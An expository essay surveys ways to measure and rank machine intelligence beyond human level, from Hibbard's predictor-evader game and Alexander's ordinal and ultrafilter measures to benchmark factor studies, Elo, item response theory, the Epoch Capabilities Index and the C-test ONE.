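The scale has no top, but every predictor whose computing time stays within a primitive recursive limit has a finite level. For any limit $f$, some predictor passes against every evader within it. In Hibbard's construction, this predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $f(n)$ steps in round $n$ and bases its guess on the results. With $f(n) = n^2$, round 30 already takes about two trillion steps. But for any predictor with a primitive recursive limit, there is an evader, also with a primitive recursive limit, that learns to evade it. That evader belongs to some level on the list, and the predictor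 fails at that level.

The pass condition is strict. An agent that can predict all but one of the evaders at level 3 gets level 2 at most, even if it can predict nearly all of those at level 1,000. An agent that guesses at random once in a million rounds will keep making mistakes forever, so it fails against every evader. Hibbard mentioned that the condition could instead accept a proportion of correct predictions between one half and one. He also followed Hutter in treating prediction as the essence of intelligence. The game never requires an agent to give up a reward now for a larger one later, as the playground slide example did.

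### The finite version

Hibbard also defined the game for machines with a limited number of internal states, reasoning that the universe appears to contain only a finite amount of information. In this version, level $m$ consists of all evaders with at most $m$ states. An evader's next bit depends on its state and on the predictor's last bit. With one state there are four evaders: one always outputs 0, one always outputs 1, one copies the predictor's last bit and one reverses it.

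A predictor can pass level 1 by keeping a list of these four evaders. In each round it predicts the bit that the first evader left on the list would output, then crosses off every evader that would have output a different bit from the one it saw. If the list is in the order given above, and both players' bits count as 0 before the game starts, the predictor makes its last mistake by round 3. Moving the reversing evader to the front lowers that limit to round 2.

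Hibbard therefore writes the grade as a pair $(m, t)$, where $t$ is the round after which the agent makes no more mistakes against any evader at its level. The two predictors get (1, 3) and (1, 2), and the one with the smaller $t$ ranks higher. Neither reaches level 2, because an evader with two states can alternate between 0 and 1. The alternation eliminates every evader on their lists, after which they output 0 forever.

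The same method works at any level, but the list grows very quickly. With ten states there are about $10^{26}$ evaders to track. Some growth in the predictor is unavoidable, because an evader can contain a copy of the predictor, work out its next guess and output the opposite. This evader needs the predictor's states and one extra bit to remember its own last output, so a predictor with $s$ states has a level below $2s$.

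A machine that works through an enormous list can thus outrank one that learns cleverly with little memory. Hibbard accepted that computing resources are an important component of his measure. He thought a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to adjust scores for the resources an agent uses was interesting, but he saw value in measuring success regardless of the resources used. Measuring success this way is reasonable for finding out what a superhuman system can do, but less suitable for comparing two designs that run on different hardware.

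### Comparing growth rates

In the version with time limits, an agent's level depends on the order of the list. If $2^n$ came first, an agent that could handle only evaders limited to $10n$ steps and one that could handle only those limited to $50n$ steps would both fail level 1, so the measure would no longer separate them.

In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) argue that the 2011 measure combines two ideas. One is to grade an agent by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow. The other is Hibbard's particular way of measuring that growth. They call this method somewhat arbitrary and survey alternatives, including classifications based on Big-O and Big-Theta notation, which computer scientists use to describe how running times increase.

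A function $f$ is $O(g)$ if there is a constant $C$ such that

$$f(n) \le C \cdot g(n)$$

for all large enough $n$. Take $n^2$ and $2^n$. Even $1{,}000n^2$ is smaller than $2^n$ from $n = 19$ onwards, and a larger constant only delays the crossing. So $n^2$ is $O(2^n)$, but $2^n$ isn't $O(n^2)$. An agent that defeats every evader with a running time of $O(2^n)$ therefore ranks above one that manages only $O(n^2)$. Big-Theta sorts functions into classes instead, and two functions share a class if each is $O$ of the other. It puts $n^2$ and $3n^2$ together and $2^n$ in a different class.

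Hibbard's list makes finer distinctions, since $50n$ and $51n$ are levels 150 and 151. But the difference between them depends on what counts as one step of computation. Big-O and Big-Theta avoid this dependence by ignoring constant factors, but they produce more ties.

Big-O also leaves some functions unordered. If two functions grow in bursts and take turns being ahead, by a factor of a thousand, then a million and so on, neither is $O$ of the other. If one agent can handle only evaders within the limit set by the first function, and another only those within the limit set by the second, Big-O ranks neither agent above the other. Hibbard's list would rank them, but the order would depend on which function came first in the list.

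### Ordinal numbers

Some functions grow faster than $2^n$, others grow faster still, and mathematicians use *ordinal numbers* to label the successive stages. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and continue with $\omega$ (omega), the smallest ordinal larger than every finite number. Then come $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and so on, followed by $\omega \cdot 2$ and later by $\omega^2$, $\omega^\omega$ and many more. Counting down from any ordinal always ends, even though counting up can go on forever. The first step down from $\omega$, for example, has to land on a finite number, say a million, and then at most a million steps remain.

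Samuel Alexander, who worked as an analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, used ordinals directly as levels of intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, introduces them through computer programs that print other programs:

- A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0.
- A program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2.
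- A short loop can print the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. It stands for $\omega$.
- A program that prints this loop stands for $\omega + 1$.

If every program that a given program prints stands for an ordinal, then the given program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of those. An ordinal that has such a program is *computable*. No program can print all the programs that stand for ordinals and no others, because it would then stand for an ordinal itself and have to print itself, so its ordinal would be larger than itself.

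Writing programs for $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and $\omega+3$ is routine. Reaching $\omega \cdot 2$ requires noticing the pattern and writing a loop that produces all of them, and $\omega^2$ requires a loop that writes such loops. Alexander conjectures that each leap of this kind takes more intelligence than the ones before. He admits the conjecture is informal, and nobody has yet measured whether it holds for people or machines.

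### What a knowing agent knows

Alexander's *knowing agent* is an ideal reasoner that receives no observations or rewards and lists facts forever. Everything it lists is true, it draws every direct inference from what it knows, and a Turing machine could produce the same list. Its level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it recognises a program. An agent that recognises only the programs for finite numbers has level $\omega$. One that also recognises the loop as standing for an ordinal has at least level $\omega + 1$.

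Ordinal levels can represent a master agent that designs an endless series of other agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. The designed agents can have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on while the master has level $\omega$. If levels were whole numbers, the series would eventually overtake the master. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* similarly examines whether the real numbers are rich enough to measure intelligence. It describes a version of Legg and Hutter's score that gives several agents 0 although, in a certain sense, some of them outperform others.

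By Alexander's main theorem, an agent A has a higher level than an agent B if A knows B's code and knows that B asserts only truths. A can write a program that prints every program B recognises as standing for an ordinal. Since A knows that B is truthful, it knows that these programs do stand for ordinals, and therefore that the new program stands for a larger ordinal than any of them. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends, so there can be no endless chain of agents in which each one knows the code and truthfulness of the next.

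From this, Alexander argues for scepticism about an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A designer presumably knows the code of what it designs and wants it to be truthful, so by the theorem the designer would have the higher level. He mentions that two designers could get around this by each writing half the code and keeping their halves secret. A more ordinary exception is a designer that doesn't know whether the new system is truthful. Developers who train a language model, for example, have its complete code but can't be sure that everything it asserts is true.

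The theorem also assumes that both agents have unlimited time. The programmers of a strong chess program know its code and could in principle work out every move by hand, but they would lose to it in any game played with a clock. So a system can rank below its designer on Alexander's scale and still be superhuman at every task the designer might give it.

Only knowledge about ordinals affects an agent's level, so two agents that recognise the same ordinals tie, even if one of them also knows all of medicine. An agent can have a higher level than another without knowing everything the other knows. Alexander expected the objection that one agent may be more intelligent in some ways and less in others, and he largely agreed with it. He replied that IQ scores also rank people, even though true intelligence probably has no single order.

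### Environments as voters

A second proposal, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019), compares acting agents by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie, regardless of the size of the difference. Alexander defends ignoring the size by noting that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are all 10,000 times larger.

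Counting votes by simple majority can produce a circle, as in this example with three environments:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Environment 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Environment 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A beats B in environments 1 and 3, B beats C in environments 1 and 2, and C beats A in environments 2 and 3. Each agent wins one comparison by two environments to one, so no agent comes first.

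Alexander avoids circles with an *ultrafilter*, a rule that determines which groups of environments are large enough to decide a vote. For any group, either that group or the remaining environments must be decisive, but not both. Adding environments to a decisive group leaves it decisive. The overlap of two decisive groups must also be decisive. If A beats B in one decisive group and B beats C in another, then A beats C throughout the overlap and so wins the vote. Every pair of agents is therefore comparable, and the order has no circles.

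With a finite number of environments, this works only if a single environment decides everything. In the table, if environments 1 and 3 together are decisive, and so are environments 1 and 2, then environment 1 is decisive on its own. This is a case of *Arrow's impossibility theorem* from the theory of elections. Relying on a single environment would make a poor measure of intelligence, because for every agent there is another that ignores its observations, plays back the same actions and earns the same reward in that environment. With infinitely many environments, ultrafilters exist in which no single environment decides, but logicians have proved that nobody can construct an explicit example.

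The order also depends on which ultrafilter one chooses. Suppose A wins in all the even-numbered environments and B in all the odd-numbered ones. One of these two sets of environments must be decisive, but the rules allow either. Each choice puts all agents in a single line, with A above B if the even-numbered set is decisive and below B if the odd-numbered set is. Alexander considers this an advantage, because different choices might represent different types of intelligence or different attitudes to risk.

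One of his theorems shows how much the method leaves out. It concerns an agent that can tell from its observations whether it is playing chess or Go, and that plays each game exactly like a specialist in that game. Most people would call this agent more capable than either specialist, but under the method it must tie with one of them. If the chess environments are decisive, for example, its skill at Go does not raise its ranking.

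### Strange intelligence

A line that ranks every pair of agents can thus depend on an arbitrary choice and discard much of what they can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weigh the great many goals and environments. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give it a very different number.

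Chilson and Schwitzgebel call humanlike patterns of ability "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman performance in some areas, subhuman performance in others, and surprising mistakes even where it excels. The idea builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant systems". For example, an image classifier may recognise objects reliably but mislabel a picture after changes that no person can see. Critics take such mistakes as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to human optical illusions, and cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to real features of the image that people can't see.

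If abilities are this uneven, a system can fail bizarrely and still have general intelligence, or get a high IQ score without having broad abilities. Two superhuman systems could also differ greatly in ways that no overall ranking would show.

The argument is strong against a complete ranking but still allows partial ones. Suppose that system P scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in vision, Q scores 70 and 60, and R scores 95 and 50. P ranks above Q whatever weights one chooses. R ranks above P only if mathematics gets more than six sevenths of the weight, so someone who considers both subjects important would still put P first. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is ahead in all computable environments, but an agent can often be ahead on every task in a limited set. How often depends on how strongly abilities correlate, which is an empirical question.

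### How closely AI abilities go together

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A common way to measure this is the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. For two tests with a correlation of $r$, it captures a share of $(1+r)/2$, which is 90% when the correlation is 0.8 and 50% when the tests are unrelated. In larger sets of human tests, the share is typically 40 to 60%.

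In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied this method to 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Only 42% of the possible scores were available. Nineteen models had scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Among these models, the first component captured 90% of the variation in scores, far more than in people.

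Part of that figure comes from later models being better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. When he analysed periods separately, the share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. In the next period, when the first models trained for long chains of reasoning appeared, it fell to 64% on a set of four benchmarks. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers beginning to specialise after they had all followed the same recipe of larger models and more data.

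The fall from 92% to 77% is tentative because it compares two groups of only seven models each. The further fall to 64% is even weaker evidence because it comes from four models. With so few, the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer compared his results with randomly shuffled scores and found a significant first component in all seven analyses that had enough models, but no significant second one. Benchmarks also distinguish less well between models as scores approach 100%, which could weaken the correlations even if the models had not become more specialised.

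He also sees evidence of specialisation in the scores after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as models gaining one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone produces most of this effect. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with science, and school arithmetic with coding.

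A larger study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), found no sign that the general factor had continued to shrink. It used a leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. In the 96 configurations with complete scores, the first component explained 79% of the variation, and the standard test again supported only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but concludes that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, the single line partly reflects a narrow choice of tests.

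The number of factors also depends on the method. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found a set of distinct, stable skills instead of one general factor. According to Zhu, they used a less strict rule for deciding how many factors to keep and found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

### The defence of a single number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, agree that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities, but they use one because it is simple and predicts well. Their method places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, even though most models took only some of the tests. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the model's single number and the benchmark's characteristics accounted for 81% of the variation in results. The number also predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual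 benchmarks did.

To test how much a single number leaves out, Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For the four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, a simple average of the remaining scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three separate factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the best-fitting methods, but with another family of methods the three factors predicted less well than the average. A buyer who wants a rough ranking could ignore a difference this small.

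A single number can be useful even if it doesn't measure one underlying ability. Krakauer distinguishes an index that summarises many test results from a cause that explains why they correlate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Developers had mostly not published the sizes of the models in Zhu's data, but about half the variation in the main factor was associated with release date. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, because newer models are better. But the ranking is weaker evidence about a future system with a very different design, whose abilities might not all improve together.

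A single line also works best for models that are far apart. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and few people would dispute that order. The ten best models of late 2025 were all within about 0.2 units of each other, less than five months of progress at the usual rate. When models are this close, specialisation can decide the order. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the images. A buyer choosing between them would learn more from their scores on each benchmark.

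## Measuring ability by the difficulty of the tasks solved

The *difficulty* of a task is a number that measures how much ability it takes to solve it. A tester can grade a system by the difficulty at which it starts to fail, so two superhuman systems get different grades if they start to fail at different difficulties. The tester can estimate difficulties from how often various systems succeed, or build tasks whose difficulty is known in advance.

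### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the best-known rating system that works from results alone. He designed it for chess, where the difficulty of a game depends on the opponent. Every player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If the players' ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

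A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is about 0.91. After each game, a common rule adjusts each player's rating by 20 times the difference between their actual and expected scores, so the 200-point favourite gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

Elo ratings can separate two chess programs that are both better than any human. If program A scores 91% against the world champion and program B scores 91% against A, then A is 400 points above the champion and B is 400 points above A. The gap between the programs is calculated entirely from games in which no human played. But if B wins every game, the results set no upper limit on the gap. To measure it, a tester would need programs of intermediate strength, each of which sometimes beats the next stronger one.

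Only the gaps matter, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. "Twice the rating" therefore means nothing.

The same formula can rank language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and each vote counts as a game. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far the models in academic papers trail the best ones available, reports a median gap of 94 points on this scale. At that gap, the better model would win about 63% of the votes. Although people don't compete in the Arena, they judge the answers, so the ratings can reflect only differences that voters notice.

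### Item response theory

Psychologists use a similar formula for test questions. In *item response theory*, a task takes the place of the opponent. The simplest version is the Rasch model of 1960, in which the probability that system $m$ solves task $t$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_t - \theta_m}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the system's ability and $\beta_t$ is the task's difficulty. A system with an ability of 3 has a 73% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 2, and a 12% chance if the difficulty is 5. A computer can estimate abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A common extension gives each task its own slope, which is steep if a small increase in ability greatly raises the chance of success.

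METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape as the curve in item response theory, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Item response theory estimates difficulty from the test-takers' results, and the test-takers can all be machines.

In the Rasch model, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, wherever on the scale it comes. Whether this makes it an interval scale is controversial. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) cites Frederic Lord's 1975 argument that if one stretches some parts of the scale and changes the formula to match, the new model fits the data exactly as well. The equal steps therefore come from the choice of formula, and the results alone establish only the order of values on the scale.

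### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, which applies item response theory to AI models. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who treat a whole benchmark as a single task. A model's expected score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope.

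Models that take several benchmarks connect them to one another. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a score of 78% for GPT-5 mini on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. If both slopes are 1, the difference in difficulty is

$$\ln\frac{0.78}{0.22} + \ln\frac{0.81}{0.19} \approx 2.7.$$

Suppose that model X was tested only on FrontierMath, model Y was tested only on the mock competition, and each scored 50%. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so X's capability is 2.7 units higher than Y's, although they never took the same test. The actual index estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Chains of such comparisons also link old models to new ones, which matters because most benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within one to three years.

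Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Zero has no special meaning, and the scale, like Elo ratings, has no maximum. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

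In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 159 for Claude Opus 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Less than a week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

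The calculation doesn't need human results, but it can include people as extra test-takers. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes them and keeps the same two anchors. Its values still differ from Epoch AI's, partly because it uses more benchmarks, leaves out eight that are easy for humans, and counts each setting of a model's thinking effort as a separate test-taker. A score of 174 therefore depends on which models and tests are included.

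The order of the models is more stable than the values. *Messier* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to a different collection of tests, and its ranking of 74 models agreed well with Epoch AI's. *Frontier Lag* replaced the ECI with two other scales, and its main finding kept the same direction. The order of models with similar scores is less certain, and Opus 5 tied with Fable 5 when only software engineering benchmarks were counted. Epoch AI calls its method an early attempt and wants better ways to ensure that different models' benchmark scores are comparable.

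### Tasks that nobody has solved

If every system fails a task, the results show only that the task is too hard for those systems. In the Rasch model, a higher difficulty always fits these failures better, so the best estimate is infinite. A problem that next year's models will solve therefore gets the same difficulty as one that will take another century. Likewise, a system that solves every task gets an infinite ability. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by assuming that extreme values are unlikely, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption.

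To compare two systems far beyond all others, somebody must first write tasks that at least one of them sometimes fails, without knowing how hard those tasks are. Difficulty can be measured from results only after some system succeeds.

### Difficulty as search effort

In an *inverse problem*, the examinee sees some data and has to find the rule that produced it. An examiner who chose the rule can mark the answers without being able to solve the problem, and can estimate how long a search for the rule would take.

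In 1973 Levin described a way to search through all possible programs without getting stuck on one that runs forever. The search proceeds in rounds. In round $k$, each program of $l$ bits runs for $2^{k-l}$ steps, so shorter programs get more time. On a machine where no program is the beginning of another, a round takes at most $2^k$ steps in total. A program of $l$ bits that needs $\tau$ steps finishes once $2^{k-l}$ reaches $\tau$, which happens in round $l + \log_2 \tau$. Apart from a small constant factor, the search therefore takes

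$$2^{l} \times \tau$$

steps. With a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, the search succeeds in round 20, after about two million steps.

The *Levin complexity* of an object $x$ is the logarithm of this effort for the program that is cheapest to find:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) : U(p) = x \,\}.$$

Each extra bit of Levin complexity doubles the search, whether it comes from a longer program or a longer running time. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it would assign a difficulty of 10 bits to any object whose shortest program is 10 bits long, even if that program took a century to run. Levin complexity is also computable, because the search can stop once it finds a program that produces the object. Any program that gave a lower value would have finished in an earlier round.

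### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this idea in their 1998 *C-test*, where the C stands for "comprehension". The examinee has to continue a series of letters. A program in a very simple computer language produces each series, and the shortest such program that the examiner can find by enumeration determines how difficult the series is.

A series can have several reasonable continuations, and it would be unfair to mark only one of them correct. The C-test therefore includes only *unquestionable* items, for which no program of comparable length gives a different answer. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this condition. The next letter is c if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice. These rules are about equally short, so the examiner must show more letters before asking for the next one.

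Dobrev calls the C-test the first IQ test for AI but objects that it examines only an "observer", a program that cannot influence its environment. He compares this to playing the stock market with pretend money, where the player's choices affect the reward but not the prices. Such a program cannot learn by experimenting, and the test leaves out planning, which he considers half of what an AI must do.

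Dobrev also objects that the examinee either finds the one rule or fails the test, whereas people understand most complicated environments only partly. He would use the output of a random program, ask for a prediction at every step, and let the examinee divide its bets among several answers. An examinee that noticed some of the regularities would then earn some of the reward.

Dobrev also objects that the program that generates the items cannot finish in practice, because the number of possible programs grows too quickly with length. He therefore thinks the paper shows only that such a test exists in theory. The test can give harder items more weight, but he would give them less, because failing a simple item is a serious fault when every item gets the same time, and a lucky guess on a hard item would raise the score undeservedly. His objection to the weighting applies to a weighted total,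 and has less force if the grade is the difficulty at which an examinee's success rate drops.

### Tests that adapt to the examinee

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, replaced letter series with environments in which the examinee acts and receives rewards. They wanted one test for any animal, human or machine, however slow or fast, and however far below or above human intelligence. They called it an *anytime* test because an examiner can stop it at any point and still get a score, though longer tests give more accurate scores.

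An adaptive test matches its tasks to the examinee's level, because an item that is far too easy or too hard reveals little. In the Rasch model, the information from one item is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the examinee's chance of success. This is 0.25 for an item with even odds and about 0.01 for one that the examinee solves 99% of the time, so one item with even odds provides as much information as about 25 of the easy ones.

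Adapting the difficulty also avoids choosing a fixed balance between simple and complex environments, which caused problems for universal intelligence. The examiner can look for the highest complexity at which a system still does significantly better than chance. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that the environments must react immediately, distinguish between agents, and have balanced expected scores. Otherwise a short test would provide little information about the agent.

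The 2010 test answers Dobrev's objection to passive observers, but he criticised Hernández-Orallo's later interactive work for using only one kind of game, in which the player moves around a maze, chasing something good and avoiding something bad. A program written for that game could do well without being an AI. In principle, the anytime test allows other classes of environment, including ones that a universal machine generates.

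### Tests built by agents of the level below

Another way to get harder tests is to use the systems that passed the easier ones. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) begin by observing that a randomly generated environment almost never contains another agent. Human intelligence evolved among other people and animals. In one experiment they cite, chimpanzees and human children were similarly good at dealing with space, quantities and causes, and the children did better only in social skills.

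They therefore put several agents into each environment and let a simplified form of evolution run. Each agent's average reward $R$ lies between −1 and 1, and its probability of dying at each step is

$$d(R) = \frac{\delta\,(1 - R)}{2} + \varepsilon.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent with the highest possible average has a 1% chance of dying, and one with the lowest has a 51% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. A new environment also replaces the old one from time to time, so agents cannot survive by specialising in it. The longer this goes on, the more likely an agent is to face capable opponents and partners. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the resulting probabilities the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*.

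They admit that nobody can compute this distribution in practice, so they propose artificial selection instead. An examiner tests a group of agents together, certifies those with the best results, and uses them to build the environments for the next level. The process doesn't depend on human language or human opponents, so it could continue far beyond human ability.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a highly intelligent agent could do worse than a less intelligent one at a low level, so a higher level might not include the lower ones. They suggest giving such an agent another chance at a higher level, where it might be placed correctly. The type of reward also matters, since agents compete for limited rewards but have a reason to cooperate when they can share them. The levels have the same weakness as Elo ratings, because a different starting group could produce a different series.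 If one agent easily beats all the others, the examiner has no harder test for it until a rival appears.

### C-test ONE

The original C-test had limited items because its simple language contained no knowledge of the world. In 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a new version, *C-test ONE*, which uses a language model as the reference machine. A prompt in ordinary English replaces the program, and the model runs it by generating text.

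The cost of a prompt depends on how predictable its words are. A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A token with probability $P$ costs $-\log_2 P$ bits, so one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. If $t$ is the visible part of a sequence and $s$ is its continuation, the difficulty is

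$$Kt_M(s \mid t) = \min_p \{\, c_M(p \mid t) + \log_2 \tau_M(p \mid t) : M(p \mid t) = s \,\},$$

where $c_M$ is the cost of the prompt $p$ for someone who has already seen $t$, and $\tau_M$ is the number of tokens that the model $M$ processes on the way to its answer, including its reasoning. If the model can continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without any hint, the prompt costs nothing and only the time counts.

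Under this definition, knowledge makes an item easier, as it does for people. For example, a list of English monarchs is long, but its name is short, and anyone who knows the list can continue it. Hernández-Orallo contrasts this with SuperARC, another recent test, which uses mostly binary sequences to exclude cultural knowledge.

Most of the process is automatic:

1. The language model Gemini 3.6 Flash invents a rule that combines facts to recall with operations to perform, and writes out the sequence. One rule, for example, takes the months in order, reverses each name and keeps three letters.
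2. The same model follows the rule several times in separate sessions. The item is *valid* if the runs agree.
3. Gemini writes other descriptions of the sequence, as well as rival rules that match the visible part and then diverge. The reference machine calculates what each one costs. If a rival is nearly as cheap as the best correct description, the examiner shows more terms or rejects the item. "Nearly" means within the cost of adding a short exception, so nobody can defend a wrong answer by attaching an exception to the right rule.
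4. The reference machine receives the visible part and various hints. If one of them leads it to the right continuation, the item is *certified*, and the cheapest successful hint sets its difficulty.
5. The examinees see only the visible part and give the next five terms. All five must be right, and each examinee gets three attempts.

Hernández-Orallo generated 151 items, of which 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 were certified. Qwen3-14B is small enough to run on a single inexpensive graphics processor and is much weaker than the best examinees.

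One certified item rotates through restaurant stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The visible part ends just before the fifth taste. Qwen3-14B failed with the hint "basic tastes" because it returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste, but it succeeded with "5 basic tastes". The successful hint adds 31.6 bits and the run took 1,184 tokens, so the difficulty is $31.6 + \log_2 1184 \approx 41.8$ bits. Several examinees made the same mistake that Qwen3-14B had made without the full hint, and 14 of the 36 attempts were correct.

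### How well the difficulties predict success

Twelve language models took the test, and their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose.

| Difficulty in bits | Certified items | Average success of all twelve models | Average success of the six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

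The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. This is strong evidence that the calculated difficulties reflect how hard the tasks are, since Hernández-Orallo did not use the examinees' results to calculate them.

But much simpler measures also work. Success correlated at −0.68 with the number of characters in Gemini's original rule, and at −0.78 with the size of the hint in bits, without the running time. The time term, which distinguishes Levin complexity from Kolmogorov complexity, therefore made almost no difference. Even a million tokens of reasoning would add only 20 bits. Hernández-Orallo kept the term for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in tasks that require long computations.

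A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its success rate falls to 50%. This is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, 143 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 87 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the ten tested models that Epoch AI also lists, ability and the ECI had a rank correlation of 0.76. The two very different methods gave similar rankings, but ten models are too few to establish close agreement.

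Hernández-Orallo calls his measure a ratio scale because bits have a real zero. As a check, he compared abilities under three reference machines and found them nearly proportional, like lengths in feet and metres. The zero still depends partly on a convention, the unit of running time. Counting in computing steps instead of tokens, with 1,024 steps to a token, would add 10 bits to every difficulty. Models with abilities of 160 and 80 would then be at 170 and 90, so the first would no longer have exactly twice the ability of the second.

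Levin complexity is also only an upper limit on the effort an item requires, so the bits don't measure how hard the examinees work. A blind search for a 160-bit solution would take about $10^{48}$ steps, more than any computer could carry out. GPT-5.6 Sol solves about half the items at that level because it finds clues in the sequence. Items with the same number of bits can differ in how many clues they offer. An encrypted sequence, for example, might have a short rule but offer none. Hernández-Orallo says such items are unlikely to get into his test, because a language model without other software cannot run the encryption and so cannot certify them.

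### The items beyond the strongest model

GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls below one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest certified item has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these two values the model's "supra-intelligence window". A much weaker model certified every item in this range.

All twelve examinees failed five of the ten items there on every attempt. Item response theory would give all five infinite difficulty, whereas C-test ONE places them between 192 and 303 bits. One of the two hardest items is a list of numbered snooker balls. The colours repeat, but calculating each number takes six steps, including squaring, adding up the digits and reversing the result. Most models continued the colours correctly but got the numbers wrong.

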